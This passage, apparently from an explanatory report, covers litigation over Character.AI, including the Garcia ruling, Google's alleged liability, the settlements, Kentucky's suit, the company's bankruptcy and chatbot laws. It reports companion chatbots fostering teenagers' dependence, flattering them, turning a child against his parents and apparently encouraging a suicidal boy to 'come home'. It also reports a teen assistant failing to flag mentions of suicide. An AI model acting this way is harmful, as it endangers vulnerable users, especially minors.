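Filtering out bad replies would not address every argument for excluding minors. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician who advised ParentsTogether Action, argues that teenagers learn from the friction of real relationships, such as a friend's reaction to a cruel joke, and that an agreeable companion deprives them of it. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, takes a more conditional view, saying children should stay away "until there are stronger safeguards".

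Excluding young users also has drawbacks. Common Sense Media acknowledges that AI companions can encourage creative writing, give sensible advice about friendship and peer pressure, and let teenagers raise subjects they can't discuss at home. But it says that none of these benefits is guaranteed and that an ordinary AI assistant may be less risky to talk to.

That reply now looks weaker. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, and by October Common Sense Media had found that most of its safeguards failed, according to *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (Chatterjee, 2026). The chatbot talked to teenagers like a friend and did not alert parents when teenagers mentioned suicide. Teenagers who leave Character.AI for a general assistant may therefore meet some of the same problems.

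Age checks raise a privacy problem. Meetali Jain, one of the families' lawyers, called the ban a "good first step" but said the company had not explained how it would protect users' privacy. Checking account data first spares most adults a selfie but means analysing their accounts to guess their age. The company's bankruptcy has since made the handling of users' data a more pressing issue. Dupré (2026) reported the bankruptcy that October in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*. According to Brinsa, in the personal blog post *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, a would-be buyer is offering $10 million for assets that include the app and the records of users' conversations, and the deal depends on transferring those records without new consent.

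Jain also worried about cutting off children who had become dependent on the bots. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports that a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, shared this worry, warned that some children might harm themselves and asked the state to issue a public warning. J.F.'s violence when his mother took his phone suggests the worry was reasonable. The company replied that it had consulted experts on teenagers' online safety, reduced chat time in stages and given users lists of mental health resources. But the phase-out took less than four weeks, which seems short for a child who had talked to the same persona every day for a year.

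The families' lawyers had different reactions. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* reported that Matthew Bergman said he had not seen a company "take responsibility in this manner" in 30 years of litigation. Restricting the app to adults was, after all, the first alternative design listed in the Texas complaint. Jain objected that the features that encourage dependence remained for adults, and therefore for any teenager who passes as one.

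## Who can be held liable, and how did the lawsuits end?

The lawyers had a legal reason to list alternative designs, because Texas requires a plaintiff who blames a product's design to prove that a safer one was available and that the defect caused the injury. The Texas families never had to prove either at trial, because Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle their case and several others. The most detailed ruling on who could be liable came in one of those other cases, which Megan Garcia filed in Florida in October 2024.

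### The Garcia suit

Judge Anne Conway summarizes Garcia's allegations in her *Order* (2025) for the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, installed Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14. He mostly talked to personas from *Game of Thrones*, and wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without the one modelled on Daenerys Targaryen. He withdrew from his family and quit the basketball team. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder but, not knowing about the app, blamed social media.

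In February 2024, Sewell Setzer III's parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and told the Daenerys chatbot that he could "come home right now". The chatbot asked him to do so, and he died by suicide moments later. Neither message mentions death, so a jury would have had to decide whether the reply encouraged his suicide or only continued a romantic role-play about reuniting.

Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, and they asked Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true and asks only whether they could plausibly amount to a legal wrong. On 21 May 2025 Conway let most of the claims go ahead:

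| Claim | What the plaintiff must prove | Conway's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | The app is a product, and a defect in it caused the injury | Allowed, for defects in the app itself |
| Failure to warn | The lack of a proper warning caused the injury | Allowed |
| Negligence | The defendants owed a duty of care, and their breach of it caused harm | Allowed |
| Negligence per se | The defendants broke a protective law, here a Florida ban on simulating sex live online for under-16s, and this caused harm | Allowed |
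| Deceptive practices | A deceptive or unfair act caused actual damage | Allowed |
| Unjust enrichment | The defendants kept a benefit that it would be unfair to keep without paying | Allowed |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Outrageous conduct caused severe distress | Dismissed |

A design-defect claim under strict liability helps families because they don't have to show that the company was careless or knew about the defect. A negligence claim requires a duty of care, and people usually have no legal duty to prevent someone else's suicide. Garcia argued that the company had such a duty because it controlled the app. Conway found no legal authority for that argument, but she accepted that the defendants had released a product with foreseeable risks that they could control.

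Some of the other claims looked harder to win at trial. Garcia said she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the dangers. That was enough at this stage, but evidence that she ignored warnings would have undermined the claim. On the deception claim, she never alleged that Sewell believed the app's "therapist" was licensed, and Conway relied instead on the allegation that he thought the characters were real. The defendants could have pointed to the notice in the chat window, and Garcia could have replied that the bots often contradicted it.

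### Are a chatbot's replies speech?

The defendants relied mainly on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech, including through court-awarded damages. They argued that Character.AI's users had a right to receive the bots' replies. Judge Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of young male customers.

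But the defendants still had to show that the bots' replies were speech. They compared the bots to video-game characters and to people on social media. The Supreme Court protects video games because they communicate ideas through dialogue, plot and characters, but Conway thought the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" do the same.

Conway also drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who wondered whether a platform that leaves moderation to a language model is still making a human choice about what to express. Conway thought Character.AI's replies resembled that situation. She was "not prepared to hold" that they are speech "at this stage", a narrower decision than ruling that they are not speech. *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments* (2025), an Associated Press story in The Star, correctly adds "at least for now".

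The law professor Eric Goldman thinks Conway was plainly wrong. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he argues that words strung together are speech by definition and that the question is who is speaking. He has a point, because Barrett's question concerns the speaker's choice, whereas the defendants were relying on the rights of listeners, which Conway had just let them assert. A listener can get ideas from a text that nobody chose word by word. Even if the replies are speech, Garcia could have argued that the First Amendment does not protect all of them from liability.

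A higher court might have settled this, but a defendant has no automatic right to appeal as soon as a federal judge refuses to dismiss a case, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* by the free-speech group FIRE. FIRE also criticised the ruling, calling its First Amendment analysis "cursory".

### Why not Section 230?

Online companies usually defend themselves with Section 230, which stops courts from treating a service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a threat on a social network, the victim generally can't sue the network for publishing it.

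Section 230 protects online services from liability for content that someone else provides. A chatbot's reply doesn't fit that description well because the company's own model writes it. The law also counts anyone responsible "in part" for creating or developing content as a provider of it. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that the protection would not cover AI-written text, but his remark was not a ruling.

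Character Technologies could have argued that users create the personas and steer the conversations. That argument is strongest for a persona's greeting, which was written by the user who created the persona, and much weaker for the screen-time message.

Conway does not list Section 230 among the defendants' main arguments. Goldman suggests that they focused on listeners partly to avoid saying whether they were publishers. If the company had claimed the chatbot's replies as its own speech, it would have been harder to argue later that someone else provided them.

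### Is the app a product?

Courts don't usually treat ideas or words as products, so plaintiffs have lost product liability cases over violent video games and Dungeons & Dragons. Conway looked instead to a Florida case in which the plaintiff said the Lyft app distracted a driver and caused a crash. The judge in that case treated the app as a product because the plaintiff blamed a defect in it, not the ideas it conveyed.

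Conway drew the same line, treating Character.AI as a product when a claim concerns defects in the app, but not when it concerns "ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects she listed included weak age checks, missing reporting tools, humanlike mannerisms and the lack of a way to exclude indecent content. She reasoned that the conversations may have harmed Sewell, but that they were possible only because of these alleged defects.

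Goldman calls this distinction between design and speech "illusory" because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. That seems too strong for a missing age check, which is unrelated to what a bot says. The criticism is fairer when the alleged defect is sycophancy, because sycophantic training shows only in the bot's words. Conway counted a bot's "Uhm" as design, so she might well have counted a tendency to agree with angry teenagers too. A bot's opinion that J.F.'s parents were hopeless would be harder to count as design.

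Goldman also argued that the lack of an age check can't be a defect because the First Amendment forbids the government from requiring one. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in June 2025, when it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. The Court has not decided whether the government can require them for chatbots.

### Google's role

Google told Allyn that it and Character Technologies were separate companies. It made the same point to Conway, arguing that it neither made nor distributed the app and was only an investor and supplier. According to Garcia, the two companies were much closer:

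- **2021:** Shazeer and De Freitas, then at Google, wanted to release LaMDA, the conversational model they had worked on. Google refused on safety and fairness grounds, and they left to start their own company.
- **May 2023:** Google began supplying the cloud computing that ran Character.AI, in return for a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares.
- **August 2024:** In a deal worth $2.7 billion, Google licensed Character Technologies' model, rehired the founders and several key employees, and gave up the note.

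Garcia alleged that the founders had left Google to avoid its safety rules while protecting its brand, and that the 2024 deal left behind "a shell of a company".

Conway allowed two theories of liability against Google. The first was that Google supplied a component of a defective product, as a parts maker might for a car. Publishing technology that others then imitated would not be enough for liability, but Garcia also alleged that Google had built the original model, contributed its own technology and supplied processors the app needed to run.

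The second theory, aiding and abetting, requires *actual knowledge* of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. On knowledge, Conway pointed to internal Google research on LaMDA's dangers, including a concern that people would read too much meaning into its words. On help, she distinguished the case from one in which the Supreme Court had declined to hold Twitter liable for terrorists' use of its ordinary public service, because Garcia alleged that Google's cloud support met Character Technologies' particular needs.

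The knowledge argument seems the weaker part. Google could have known in 2021 that an earlier model had risks without knowing in 2023 that a different company's app was defective. Goldman adds that Google might have had evidence that somebody fixed the problems between those dates, which Conway could not consider yet. Goldman also worries that the component theory could make any model supplier liable for every product built on its model. Conway's reasoning is narrower because it depends on Google's alleged involvement in this particular app.

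The $2.7 billion deal attracts the most attention, but it matters less to causation because it came after Sewell's death and after J.F.'s parents found his chats. At most, it helps show how close the companies already were.

The founders' personal liability also remained undecided. Conway gave Garcia time to gather evidence on whether a Florida court had jurisdiction over the founders, and allowed them to object to jurisdiction again after 90 days. Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Shazeer has since moved to OpenAI.

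### Arbitration and the settlements

J.F.'s mother told senators in September 2025 that Character Technologies had forced her family's Texas suit into arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a judge and jury. She said the company relied on terms her son had supposedly accepted at 15, which capped its liability at $100, and then refused to take part in the arbitration. The company denied having claimed the $100 limit in her case. Arbitration would have kept most of the evidence out of public view.

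In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle Garcia's suit and others in Texas, Colorado and New York. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the court documents disclosed no terms and that judges still had to approve the agreements. OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* puts the total at five cases.

The Garcia settlement took much longer to finish than planned. Conway dismissed the case that month but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). In February the settlement was still pending and an Orlando law firm was demanding a share of the fees, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, says the case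 was "settled and dismissed" in October. It is unclear whether the Texas, Colorado and New York agreements were completed.

These settlements leave the legal questions much as they were in May 2025. Other judges can follow Conway's reasoning, but a trial judge's ruling does not bind them, and no appeals court reviewed it. Outsiders also can't infer much about fault from payments of unknown size, because companies also settle to avoid legal costs and bad publicity.

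### Kentucky's suit

Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its founders on 8 January 2026, the day after news of the settlements. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) accuses them of "unfair, deceptive, and dangerous acts" and of marketing the app as harmless entertainment. A private settlement can't end a state's case. A state enforcing consumer law can also seek penalties and product changes without proving that the product made a particular child ill.

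A fuller version of the allegations became public in October. Besides the replies about self-harm that Oberoi could not reproduce, Kentucky alleges that the company collected data from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent. Jones reports that the state also accuses the company of using minors' personal and emotional disclosures to improve its model and concealing this.

### What the bankruptcy changes

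On 12 October 2026 Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating under a court's supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. It had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that also mentions "potential litigation related liabilities", so the lawsuits seem to have been one of several causes.

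A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most private lawsuits against the company. That should include one that Gibbs Mura, the law firm behind *Character.AI Charged With Teen Mental Health Harm in Lawsuit* (2026), announced in August. Injured families can still file claims in the bankruptcy, but they are normally paid after lenders with collateral and may receive only part of what they are owed. The pause does not usually protect other defendants, which makes Conway's decision to keep Google in the case more useful to future plaintiffs.

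State enforcement is less restricted by the bankruptcy. Kentucky can generally continue a case that protects the public and ask a judge to order changes to the app. It can also win a financial penalty, but it can't collect the money outside the bankruptcy.

The planned sale creates another difficulty for families because a buyer could run the same app without being liable for past injuries. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company asks to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. A company called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the app and its models with a bid of over $32 million, and Disney will pay $20 million for a licence and some other assets, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

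Forty-one states and Washington, D.C., objected to the handling of users' data, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The first group reserved its rights two days after the bankruptcy filing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The company now promises not to transfer under-18 accounts or their data to the buyer.

That is a real concession, but it may miss teenagers whom the company wrongly classed as adults, and it doesn't cover the models, which may have learned from children's chats. Jones wants the judge to pause the sale until somebody has checked, and notes that the Federal Trade Commission has made other companies destroy models built on improperly collected data. Deleting a model would cost the buyer far more than deleting old chats, and so would also cost the creditors more, who may include the injured families.

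### New laws and new defendants

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, avoids some of the arguments in the Garcia case. Operators of companion chatbots must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. When they know a user is a minor, they must also tell the user they are talking to AI, suggest a break at least every three hours and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit material. Someone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

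A family suing under this law would not need to prove that an app is a product, but would still have to link the violation to an injury. The law's duties also do not clearly cover a bot that turns a child against his parents.

Katie McQue reported for NPR that Google has helped draft state chatbot laws. Google has an interest in how those laws define the responsible company, because it has ties to Character.AI and runs its own chatbot, Gemini.

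OpenAI now faces similar claims. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued it over his suicide, alleging design defects, failure to warn and negligence. That November the Texas families' lawyers helped bring seven more suits over ChatGPT. OpenAI blamed Adam's misuse of the chatbot and reportedly also invoked Section 230. The Section 230 defense looks even weaker for OpenAI than it would have for Character.AI, because no outside creator wrote a persona for ChatGPT to play. Google faces a similar claim over Gemini, and in that case it can't argue that a separate company made the chatbot.
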